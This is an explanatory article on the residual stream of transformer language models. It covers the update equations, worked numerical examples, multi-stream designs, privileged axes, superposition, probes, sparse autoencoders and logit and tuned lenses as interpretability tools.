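# The residual stream of a transformer, and what readouts, patches and steering show about it

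## What is the residual stream, and how does each layer change it?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It processes text in small pieces and keeps a vector, a long ordered list of numbers, for each piece. The layers run one after another, and each computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. The residual stream is this running total for each piece of text, from before the first layer to after the last. Layers can pass information to later layers only through the residual stream, so researchers who study what happens inside language models often work on these vectors.

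Researchers test the vectors in the residual stream in three ways. A readout is a function that predicts something from one of the vectors, such as the next word or the truth of a sentence, without changing the model. Activation patching replaces all or part of a vector in one run of the model with its value from another run, then lets the later layers run as usual. Steering adds a fixed vector, scaled to a chosen strength, to the residual stream while the model runs. Interpreting the results of any of these tests requires knowing how the model computes the vectors, and a small example is simple enough to work out by hand.

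### Tokens, embeddings and the update rule

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the company DeepSeek, describes models with a vocabulary of about 128,000. The model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. The row is a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from several hundred in small models to many thousands in large ones. This initial vector depends only on the token, so the word "bank" starts with the same numbers in a text about rivers as in a text about loans, and the layers have to add the information that distinguishes the two meanings.

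A transformer block consists of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. (The word "layer" does double duty in this literature: "layer 10" means the tenth block, both parts together.) In a notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, let x(l, i) be the state at layer l and position i, which means the value of the residual stream at the i-th token once layer l has finished. The embedding is x(0, i). One block then does this:

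m(l, i) = x(l−1, i) + Attn( x(l−1, 1), …, x(l−1, i) )

x(l, i) = m(l, i) + FFN( m(l, i) )

Here Attn is the output of the block's attention layer at position i, FFN is the output of its feed-forward layer, and m(l, i) is the state halfway through the block. All of these are vectors of length d, so the model can add them coordinate by coordinate. The attention layer takes in the states at every position up to and including i, while the feed-forward layer takes in only m(l, i).

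After the last layer, number L, the model turns the state into one score for each vocabulary entry:

scores(i) = x(L, i) · U

The unembedding matrix U has d rows and one column per vocabulary entry, so a vocabulary entry's score is the dot product of the final state with that entry's column. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

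The equations leave out normalisation, the rescaling of a state before an attention layer, a feed-forward layer or the unembedding takes it in. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Llama 2 and DeepSeek's V4 models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In modern models, as Ferrando and colleagues describe, this step comes before each attention and feed-forward layer, so the model normalises a copy and leaves the stream itself unchanged. Doubling every number in a state therefore doesn't change what the next attention layer takes in, but it halves the relative weight of what that layer adds, so the strength of a steering vector means little unless we also know the length of the state it is added to.

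### What attention and feed-forward layers do

Only attention lets the vector at one position influence the vector at another. In *Formulation*, a set of course notes on transformer notation, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) describe attention as the communication between positions, while the feed-forward layer applies to each position independently.

An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side, and the outputs of all of them go into the stream by addition. A head at position i first computes how much weight to give each position up to its own. It multiplies the state at i by one learned matrix, which gives a query, and the state at each position j by another, which gives a key. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key, is the score for that position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights a(i, j) that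 sum to one. The head then multiplies each state by two further matrices, called value and output, and adds up the results with those weights:

head(i) = a(i, 1) · x(l−1, 1) · V · O + … + a(i, i) · x(l−1, i) · V · O

The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them and which part of the stream the copy goes into. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, emphasizes that one can describe either half of a head without the other. This separation applies to the matrices, but both halves take the states as input, so an edit to the state at position j can change both how much weight position j receives and what the head copies from it.

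An attention head's value vectors often have only 64 or 128 entries, while the stream has thousands, so a head can copy only a small part of a state at a time.

The sum stops at i because a position has access only to itself and earlier positions. The model learns to predict each next token, which would be trivial if it had access to the text that follows.

The feed-forward layer is simpler. It commonly has about four neurons for each dimension of the stream. Each neuron takes the dot product of the state with its input vector, passes the result through a non-linear function (the simplest choice keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero), and multiplies its output vector by the resulting number. The layer's output is the sum over all neurons. Geva and colleagues suggested in 2021 that one can think of the input vectors as pattern detectors and the output vectors as what the model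 adds when a pattern is present. In many large models, a router now picks a few feed-forward networks from a large set for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picks 6 out of 256 and also runs one that serves every token. The selected networks still add their output to the stream.

### A worked example with two positions

A small example model has d = 2, one block, one attention head, one neuron and no normalisation. The text has two tokens, with state (2, 0) at position 1 and (0, 1) at position 2.

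At position 2 the head attends to position 1 with weight 0.75 and to itself with weight 0.25. (Scores of 1.1 and 0 would give these weights, since e^1.1 is about 3.) The head copies states unchanged, so it adds 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 1) = (1.5, 0.25). The state at position 2 becomes (1.5, 1.25).

Now the neuron computes max(0, first coordinate minus second), which is 0.25. Its output vector is (0, 4), so it adds 0.25 × (0, 4) = (0, 1), and the state becomes (1.5, 2.25). The vocabulary has two words, A and B. A's column in the unembedding is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1), so A scores 1.5 and B scores 2.25. Softmax gives B a probability of about 68%.

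Since every step is an addition, one can split the final scores by where they came from:

| Source | Vector added at position 2 | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Attention head | (1.5, 0.25) | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Neuron | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Final state | (1.5, 2.25) | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Ferrando and colleagues write out the same decomposition for a full model, with one term for every head and every feed-forward layer, and much interpretability work starts from it. The contributions add up exactly, but a component's own term can be far from the difference that removing it makes. In the table, the head contributes 1.25 points to A's score relative to B's. Without the head, the state stays at (0, 1), the neuron computes max(0, −1) = 0, and the final scores are 0 for A and 1 for B. B's lead grows from 0.75 to 1, a change of only 0.25. The head's output had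 activated the neuron, so removing the head also removes the neuron's one-point contribution in B's favour.

The head's attention weights and what it copies can also change separately. If the weights are swapped, so that position 1 gets 0.25 and position 2 gets 0.75, the head adds (0.5, 0.75), the neuron outputs 0, and the final state is (0.5, 1.75). If the weights stay the same but the head copies only first coordinates, it adds (1.5, 0), the neuron outputs 0.5, and the final state is (1.5, 3).

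Without any blocks, the vector at position 2 would go straight from embedding to unembedding, and the scores would depend only on the current token. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

### The grid of layers and positions

Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions. The stream's states form a grid, with positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top. For a prompt of ten tokens, the grid has ten columns and 35 rows, one for the embeddings and one for the output of each layer. That makes 350 states, or 896,000 numbers. Researchers sometimes also work on the 340 states between attention and feed-forward within the layers.

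Information travels upwards within a column, and upwards and to the right between columns. If someone edits the state at layer 10 in column 4, the edit can change columns 4 to 10 in layers 11 to 34, which is 168 states. Columns 1 to 3 and the other states at layer 10 do not change. The scores for the next token come from the top of column 10, so the edit affects them only if attention heads in later layers carry information from column 4 to column 10, directly or through columns in between. An edit to the top state of column 4 cannot affect the continuation, because no attention layer comes after it.

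When the model generates text, it adds each chosen token as a new column on the right and computes that column's states. The old columns keep their values because they cannot depend on anything to their right.

### Where the idea comes from

Adding a layer's output to its input is an older idea than the transformer. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced residual networks for image recognition in 2015, in which each layer learns a change to add to its input, called the residual. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea further back, to highway networks and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues built the same kind of connection into the transformer in 2017. For some years people saw it mainly as an aid to training deep networks, and they often called the vectors in the middle of a transformer embeddings, as if each one still represented its own token.

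Elhage and colleagues argued for the name "residual stream" partly because the vector at a position often holds a lot of information about other tokens, which makes the older term "embedding" misleading. They describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers pass information to one another. This has three consequences that later experiments rely on.

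What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. An early attention head can add information that a layer more than twenty layers later uses, without the layers in between changing it. Finding information in the state at layer 20 therefore does not show that layer 20 helped produce it.

A layer can remove information from the residual stream only by adding a vector that cancels it. In the worked example, a second head that attends wholly to its own position and copies with the sign reversed would add (−1.5, −2.25) to the final state, leaving (0, 0). Elhage and colleagues found what they call hints of this in trained models. Some neurons have output vectors that point nearly opposite to their input vectors, and some heads attend mostly to the current token while their value and output matrices largely reverse what they copy. This evidence is only suggestive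 because it comes from the weights, and they add that these components may delete information only under certain conditions.

In a 50-layer model with four neurons per stream dimension in each layer, the first 25 layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers have to get their input through that same stream. The embeddings take up a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, but the rest are still far too few for every neuron to have its own. The model must therefore store many things in overlapping directions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They also call the stream deeply linear, a description that later work has disputed.

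Their detailed analysis covers toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. The update rule above holds for any standard transformer by construction. How large trained models divide the space in the stream can't be determined from the toy models and has to be measured.

### Models with several streams

A transformer typically keeps one vector per position, though several open models released in 2026 keep four.

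The idea goes back to hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a way to widen the residual path without widening the layers themselves. The state at a position becomes a small table X with n rows, one per stream, each of length d. An attention or feed-forward layer F then changes it as follows:

new X = M · X + w · F( r · X )

The n read weights in r blend the n streams into one vector of the usual length, and F works on that vector as before. The n write weights in w set how much of F's output goes into each stream. M is an n-by-n matrix that mixes the streams with one another as they bypass the layer. When n = 1 and r, w and M all equal one, the formula is the ordinary update. The extra arithmetic is slight. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanations of model architectures, cites a test on a 7-billion-parameter model in which the operations per token rose from 13.36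 to 13.38 billion. However, the wider state still takes up memory and takes time to move.

In the ordinary design, the old state passes each layer unchanged, but an unconstrained M can change it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 blocks and applies such a matrix in 86 places. If each one enlarged the state by 10%, the state would grow by a factor of about 3,600. *mHC* reports that plain hyper-connections suffer from severe training instability for this reason. The constrained version it presents, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every entry of M to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. Multiplying a state by any number of such matrices cannot enlarge it. To meet the condition, the model makes all entries positive and then rescales columns and rows in turn. *DeepSeek-V4* reports using 20 rounds of this rescaling.

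DeepSeek uses the constrained version with four streams in V4-Pro, V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash. Z.ai's documentation for *GLM-5.3-Flash* also lists mHC as part of the architecture, and Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, puts the number of streams at four. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report, describes a modified form, also with four streams. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reportedly has four streams and no mixing matrix, but the source is a news article reposted on gmagazine, not Alibaba's own report. Most published experiments use standard transformers such as Gemma-3-4B, which have a single stream.

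In an experiment on a four-stream model, the state at one layer and position is all four vectors together, which in V4-Flash is 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers. Patching one of the four changes only part of the state, and a readout trained on r · X uses only the blend that one particular layer takes in. Because the columns of M sum to one, mixing leaves the sum of the four streams unchanged, and this sum changes only by what the layers add, as the old single stream did. But two states with the same sum can lead to different results, because each layer has its own read weights. The final merge into one vector before the unembedding also uses a learned set of weights rather than a plain sum.

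Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured how V4-Flash uses its four streams. The streams start as identical copies of the embedding but separate quickly. From layer 1 onwards, their average cosine similarity is about 0.40, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. A typical attention or feed-forward layer effectively uses about two of the four streams, and which two changes with depth. Layers read mainly from streams 0 and 1 at 32 of the 44 places in the first half of the network, and from streams 2 and 3 at 36 of the 42 in the second half. A readout fitted to one stream could therefore lose its signal halfway through the network because the information has moved to another stream, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had discarded it.

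In the same study, Zhao and colleagues switched off the mixing between the four streams in the last 21 layers, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by only 1.9%. Switching it off in the first 22 layers raised perplexity by 41%. This suggests that the streams run almost separately in the upper half of the model, joined mainly by the layers that read from and write to them. Other models may differ. Zhao and colleagues cite work on much smaller hyper-connection models in which a single stream dominated throughout.

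In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether streams that look alike can replace each other. They trained a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters, set two of its streams to zero at a given layer, and measured how far the predictions moved. They then restored one of the two streams from a saved run and measured again. When streams 0 and 2 were zeroed, restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the damage, averaged over layers, and restoring stream 2 undid 75%. For streams 1 and 3, the figures were 82% for stream 3 and 67% for stream 1, although the two held fairly similar representations, so similarity between two streams is a poor guide to whether one can replace the other.

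Two details of the method limit what these figures show. First, restoring stream 3 while stream 1 stays at zero is the same as removing stream 1 alone, so the 82% means that losing stream 1 alone does little harm compared with losing both. This could happen without stream 3 taking over any work from stream 1. Second, mHC computes r, w and M partly from the state, so an edit to a stream can also change how later layers blend the streams. Peng and colleagues froze the mixing matrices at their values from the unedited run. This isolates the content of the streams, but it also means that the edited model could not respond fully as it normally would. In V4-Flash the freeze might matter little for M, at least in the lower half, where Zhao and colleagues replaced each matrix with its average over many tokens and perplexity rose by 0.2%. They did not do the same for the read and write weights.

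Peng and colleagues remark that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several, and the newest designs depart further from that assumption. In V4.1-Flash, according to Raschka, each layer blends its four streams using read weights computed by the preceding layer, so the four vectors alone no longer determine what happens next. If a researcher patches all four vectors but not the four read weights, part of the target run's state remains.

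Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses a different design, called attention residuals. Moonshot AI's *Attention Residuals* compares the ordinary residual stream to a recurrent network, since both compress everything that came before into one running total. In the new design, a layer instead takes a weighted combination of the outputs of earlier layers at the same position, as Raschka also explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In a standard transformer, replacing the state at layer 20 replaces everything the first 20 layers left at that position for later layers to use. With attention residuals, later layers can still draw on the earlier outputs directly, so the original information can still reach them unless the researcher replaces those outputs too.

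## Why does a vector in the stream not say what it means?

The 2,560 numbers in a state of Gemma-3-4B have no assigned meanings. Training adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions, and this does not require the 700th number to stand for something a person could describe, or for the same thing as the 700th number in another model. A number's effect depends on the weights that later layers apply to it. Two models could hold identical states at layer 10 and still predict different words because their later layers differ.

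### A state with three coordinates

A very small model is enough to separate what a state contains from what the model uses. Its state has three coordinates, (a, b, c), and everything that happens after this state amounts to one formula:

output = 2a + 4c

The inputs are either positive or negative, as film reviews might be. Every positive input produces the state (1, 1, 0) and every negative one produces (−1, −1, 0). These are the model's natural states, meaning the states it produces on ordinary input without an edit. The output is 2 for a positive input and −2 for a negative one.

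On ordinary inputs, the output depends only on a. Coordinate b carries the same information as a, so it can be used to tell positive inputs from negative ones, but its weight in the formula is zero. Coordinate c has the largest weight but doesn't affect the output on ordinary inputs, because it is always 0. Setting it to 1 would raise the output by 4, which is the full difference between the outputs for a positive and a negative input.

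Swapping a and b leaves both natural states unchanged, so no collection of these states, however large, can show which coordinate the model uses and which it ignores. Here the formula makes the answer obvious, but a real model has dozens of layers in place of the formula.

### Rotating the whole model

The axes in which we write a state down are arbitrary too. Let R be a rotation, a d-by-d matrix that turns all vectors together without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Its transpose undoes it, so R · Rᵀ is the identity matrix. Now rotate every state in the model:

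x′ = x · R

Some matrices read from the stream: the query, key and value matrices, the input weights of the feed-forward layers, and the unembedding. Multiply each of these by Rᵀ on the left. Other matrices write to the stream: the embedding matrix, the output matrices of the attention heads, and the output weights of the feed-forward layers. Multiply each of these by R on the right. A layer that reads a rotated state then computes

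x′ · (Rᵀ · W_read) = x · R · Rᵀ · W_read = x · W_read

which is what it computed before. Its attention weights and neurons therefore take the same values as before. If h stands for those values, the layer adds h · W_write · R to the stream, and

x′ + h · W_write · R = (x + h · W_write) · R

The next state is also a rotated version of what it was before. This is true at every layer up to the unembedding, so the next-token scores all stay the same, even though every number in every state may have changed.

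The argument holds for RMSNorm once the learned scale of each coordinate has moved into the matrix that follows, because RMSNorm's divisor depends only on the length of the state, which a rotation preserves. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from the others. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard fix, which comes from *SliceGPT* (2024) and turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. Engineers use this result to compress models. *SliceGPT* rotates a model before deleting rows and columns of its matrices, and *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models to remove extreme values, so that four bits per number are enough.

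Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that no set of axes is special. The relevant objects are directions, which are vectors of length one in the space of states. The amount of a direction in a state is the dot product of the two.

In the three-coordinate model, take the rotation that moves the axis of a to (2, −1, 2)/3, the axis of b to (2, 2, −1)/3 and the axis of c to (−1, 2, 2)/3. A positive input now gives the state (4/3, 1/3, 1/3) and a negative one gives (−4/3, −1/3, −1/3). If we call the new coordinates p, q and r, the formula becomes

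output = 2q + 4r

and the outputs are still 2 and −2. All three numbers now differ between positive and negative inputs, and the largest of them has no weight in the formula at all. The direction that never varies still exists. Its amount in the positive state is −4/9 + 2/9 + 2/9 = 0, but nobody would find it by looking for a coordinate that stays at zero.

### Coordinates that stand out in trained models

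The rotation argument proves that a model could work equally well in any axes, but in practice training does not leave all axes alike. Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates in large models take values up to 20 times those of any other. This should not happen if the axes are arbitrary, because a strong direction would spread over all d coordinates and contribute only about 1/√d of its length to each.

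Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached extreme values somewhere in the test text. They also used a more general measure, kurtosis, which is high when a few numbers in a list lie far from the rest. Normally distributed numbers have a kurtosis of 3, and a state built from randomly oriented directions should have a kurtosis near 3. The model's states had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 when the states were randomly rotated.

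They then rotated the model itself, using a version with RMSNorm. The loss (the average prediction error) stayed at about 3.02, changing less than it does between two training runs with different random starting weights. So the trained model has special axes but predicts about as well without them. They also trained a model that used one set of axes for the stream and another for the computation inside the layers. It learned as well as the ordinary model, and the extreme values appeared only in the axes used for computation.

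That left the training algorithm, Adam, as the most likely cause. Adam scales each weight's update according to that weight's own past gradients, so its result depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps in proportion to the gradient, so its result does not depend on them. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained the same model with both. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive, though it comes from a forum post about one model with 12 million parameters. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports their conclusion, reporting that a variant of Adam that keeps its running averages in rotated axes almost eliminated the outliers.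 Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, credit a different optimiser, Muon, with removing privileged axes. Their recipe also changes the normalisation and the embeddings, so Muon's own contribution is hard to judge.

Some coordinates are far more extreme than these outliers. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that coordinates 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B reach up to about 2,600 at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, while the median coordinate is about 0.2. When they set these four numbers (two coordinates at each of two tokens) to zero at layer 2, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text. When they instead set each number to its average value, accuracy stayed at 69%. The model depends on these numbers,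 but they hardly vary with the text, so the largest values in the state carry almost no information about what the text says.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B the feed-forward layer of block 2 adds the huge values, and the feed-forward layer of block 31 cancels them by adding their opposites. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single coordinate in the input to such a feed-forward layer controls whether the values appear. Whether models need them is still disputed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalisation, with no loss in language modelling. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that models with 160 and 290 million parameters rebuilt them inside a separate, protected channel from which the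 models produced their answers, and takes this as evidence that the values serve a function. The two experiments changed different parts of the design, so both results can hold if models build these values only where their normalisation makes them useful, as they may.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used 12 models to test whether the less extreme coordinates mean anything individually. They used one set of sentences to match each coordinate in one model to the best-correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on other sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that had the same sign in all 12 pairs. They found similar gaps when they matched coordinates to brain scans of people reading and to linguistic properties such as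 whether a sentence is grammatical. A rotation fitted to maximise the match did far better than the models' own axes in every comparison. For pairs of models that differed only in their random starting point and data order, the gap was close to zero before training and grew during it, which fits the suspicion about Adam.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, goes further in the other direction and claims that separately trained copies of a model differ by a uniformly random rotation. Across nine versions of the small model Pythia-70m, a tool fitted to the states of one version did worse on another's than guessing the average state. Once a single fitted rotation aligned the two versions, the tool worked almost as well as on its own model. This is good evidence that the versions share much of their geometry but few of their axes. The evidence that the rotation is uniformly random is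 weaker. Directions in which the states barely vary do little to constrain the fit, so that part of the rotation would look random anyway, and the result of de Varda and colleagues suggests a slight preference for shared axes. The preprint has a single author, and nobody has yet repeated the test on a large model.

In a trained model, a coordinate is slightly more likely than a random direction to be meaningful, but much less likely than a direction found by searching.

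### More directions than dimensions

Superposition makes directions hard to interpret. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so any further direction must overlap with at least one of them.

Take two dimensions and three directions at angles of 120 degrees:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Three unit vectors in a plane can be spaced 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose that each stands for one property of the text, and that the model adds the vector to the state when the property is present. If only the first property is present, the state is the first vector, (1, 0), and its dot products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Neurons that set negative numbers to zero turn these into 1, 0 and 0, which correctly shows that only the first property is present, even though the vectors overlap.

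If the first and second properties are both present, the state is u₁ + u₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and the amounts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The neurons still pick out the right two properties, but at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors add up to (0, 0), the same state as when none is present. Superposition therefore works well only when few properties are present at once.

The state (0.5, 0.87) is also exactly −u₃. Even someone who knows all the directions cannot tell from this state alone whether the first two properties are present or the third is present with a negative sign. Breaking a state in superposition into a unique set of parts requires a further assumption about how the model uses its directions, for instance that amounts are never negative.

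### The experimenter supplies the label

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. The model learned to predict legal moves without ever receiving the board. To find out whether its states contained the board position, they trained probes, which are classifiers that predict a label from a state, to label each square "black", "white" or "empty". Linear probes, which can only measure how far a state lies along fixed directions, got about a fifth of the squares wrong. Probes with an extra non-linear layer got fewer than 2% wrong in the best case. The model seemed to keep track of the board, but not along directions.

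In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. With the new labels, linear probes classified almost every square correctly.

A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m · t = 1, so the black cases are (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any linear function αm + βt + γ has the same sum, 2γ, over the two black cases as over the two white ones, so it cannot be positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones. A state that contains t and the m for each disc as directions determines the colour of every disc, but no linear probe can find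 the colour from m and t alone. On positions with Black to move, t is constant, and the black/white labels coincide with the player/opponent labels.

The model predicts moves for both players, and a move is legal only if it traps the opponent's discs, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful labels than colours. This makes sense in hindsight, but a person had to think of trying them. A linear probe may do poorly because the information is missing or not linear, or only because the experimenter chose the wrong labels. Even when a probe does well, its labels may not be the right description. "Yours" could equally be "discs that the next move might flip", since the two labels agree on most discs in many positions.

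Sparse autoencoders reverse the order and find directions first, leaving the labels for later. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and researchers now often apply the method to the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with a long list of directions, usually many more than the stream has dimensions. For each state x it computes strengths f and uses them to rebuild the state:

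f = max(0, x · E + e)

rebuilt x = f · D + k

The rows of D are the directions, and D, E, e and k are all learned. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total strength, so that only a few directions are active for any one state. This in effect assumes that superposition is sparse and that strengths are never negative, the same assumptions that made the two-dimensional case solvable. Each direction with its strength is a feature. To label a feature, researchers usually give a language model some texts on which the feature is strongly active and ask for a description. They then score the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active on other texts.

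Joshi, Mueller and colleagues explain in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that such a score shows that the description separates texts on which the feature is active from texts on which it isn't. It does not show that the feature affects the output, or that the autoencoder has found the only possible set of features. For example, an autoencoder trained on the three-coordinate model's states would need only two features, one along (1, 1, 0) and one along (−1, −1, 0). The labels "positive review" and "negative review" would get perfect scores, but each feature would mix a, which the model uses, with b, which it doesn't, and no feature would represent c.

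Joshi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, who found that automatic scores can be high even for autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights. A likely reason is that the update rule keeps each token's embedding in its state even when the layers are random, so a feature can be active only on the word "the". The label "the word 'the'" would then be accurate, but it wouldn't describe anything the model had learned to compute. Scores from a trained model therefore mean little unless they are compared with scores from a random one. A label that passes this comparison is still a hypothesis about what the feature does, and testing it means changing the feature and watching the output.

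### Additive, but linear in what?

Whether changing a state has a predictable effect is a separate question. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues called the stream deeply linear because each layer begins by applying a matrix to the state and ends by applying another, then adds the result to the stream. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. A function is linear in this sense if adding v to any input changes the output by the same amount, and adding 2v changes it by twice as much.

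Hewitt accepts that a late state is the sum of everything the layers have added. But if someone adds a vector v at layer 10, every later layer receives a different state and adds something different, so the final state is not the old one plus v or any simple function of v. He also points out that being a sum is a weak property, because even in a network without residual connections, each layer's state is a weighted sum of all layer outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest.

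The worked example with two words, A and B, shows how badly intuition can fail. Its neuron adds (0, 4) multiplied by the first coordinate minus the second, or nothing if that difference is negative. Now add a vector just before the neuron:

| Vector added | State before the neuron | Final scores (A, B) | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1.5, 1.25) | (1.5, 2.25) | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | (2.5, 1.25) | (2.5, 6.25) | 3.75 |
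| (−1, 0) | (0.5, 1.25) | (0.5, 1.25) | 0.75 |

Adding the vector (1, 0) increases B's lead by 3 points, even though (1, 0) is A's own column in the unembedding. This happens because the added vector also drives the neuron. Adding the opposite vector leaves the lead unchanged.

Part of the 2021 claim still holds. The rotation argument depends only on layers reading and writing through matrices, however non-linear they are in between. What a layer adds also stays in the sum with weight 1, whereas in Hewitt's network without residual connections it drops out after one layer. The product of one layer's write matrix and a later layer's read matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call "virtual weights", still gives the earlier layer's direct effect on the later one's input, up to a normalisation scale that depends on the state. This product leaves out every effect that passes through the layers in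 between.

One of Hewitt's supporting points is that a feed-forward layer does not add a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors, because his formula normalises the sum before adding it. This is true of Gemma 3, which normalises the layer's input and output, but not of Llama 2, which normalises only the input. His main objection is that nothing in the architecture guarantees that an added vector will have the effect its label suggests, and this holds for both models.

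Added vectors do often work, at least roughly, and Hewitt finds this empirical result fascinating. He suspects that residual connections make it easier for training to find functions in which additions carry through to later layers. He advises judging each method by its results rather than by appealing to the architecture. The same applies to the logit lens, which multiplies a state from the middle of the network by the unembedding matrix to get a list of likely next words. The unembedding was trained on final states, so only experiments can show whether it gives sensible answers on earlier ones.

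## What does a readout show?

### Vocabulary lenses

The logit lens is the simplest readout because it needs no training. For a state x from any layer, with norm for the model's final normalisation and U for the unembedding matrix, its formula is:

logit lens(x) = softmax( norm(x) · U )

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing to the stream. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. On GPT-2, its predictions move fairly steadily towards the model's final prediction over successive layers.

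In the worked example with the two words A and B, the logit lens gives B a probability of 73% on the embedding (0, 1). After the attention head has run, the state is (1.5, 1.25) and the lens gives A 56%. After the neuron has run, the lens gives B 68%. The 56% is not evidence that the model's answer was briefly A, because that reading leaves out the neuron, which is part of how the model computes its answer.

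Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens is unreliable on several models released after GPT-2. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word in more than half of the layers is often just the current input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also favours some words regardless of the text. To measure this, they averaged the lens's probabilities over a large amount of text, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages:

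KL(p, q) = sum over all words v of p(v) · log₂( p(v) / q(v) )

This measure is zero when the distributions p and q agree. It was 4 or 5 bits for most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size.

They suggest two causes. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and the logit lens drops it. The directions that carry a piece of information may also change with depth, while the unembedding fits only the last layer. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer l:

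tuned lens(x) = logit lens( x · A(l) + b(l) )

Training freezes the model's weights and adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's. The target is the model's output, right or wrong, so training needs no human labels. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text much better. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B.

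A lens may predict the output well partly because it imitates the layers it skips. Suppose the neuron in the worked example adds (0, 1) on a typical input. A tuned lens with b = (0, 1) then turns the state (1.5, 1.25) into the scores 1.5 and 2.25, the same as the final scores, although the neuron has not run yet. The lead for B comes from b, which is the same for every input, rather than from the state.

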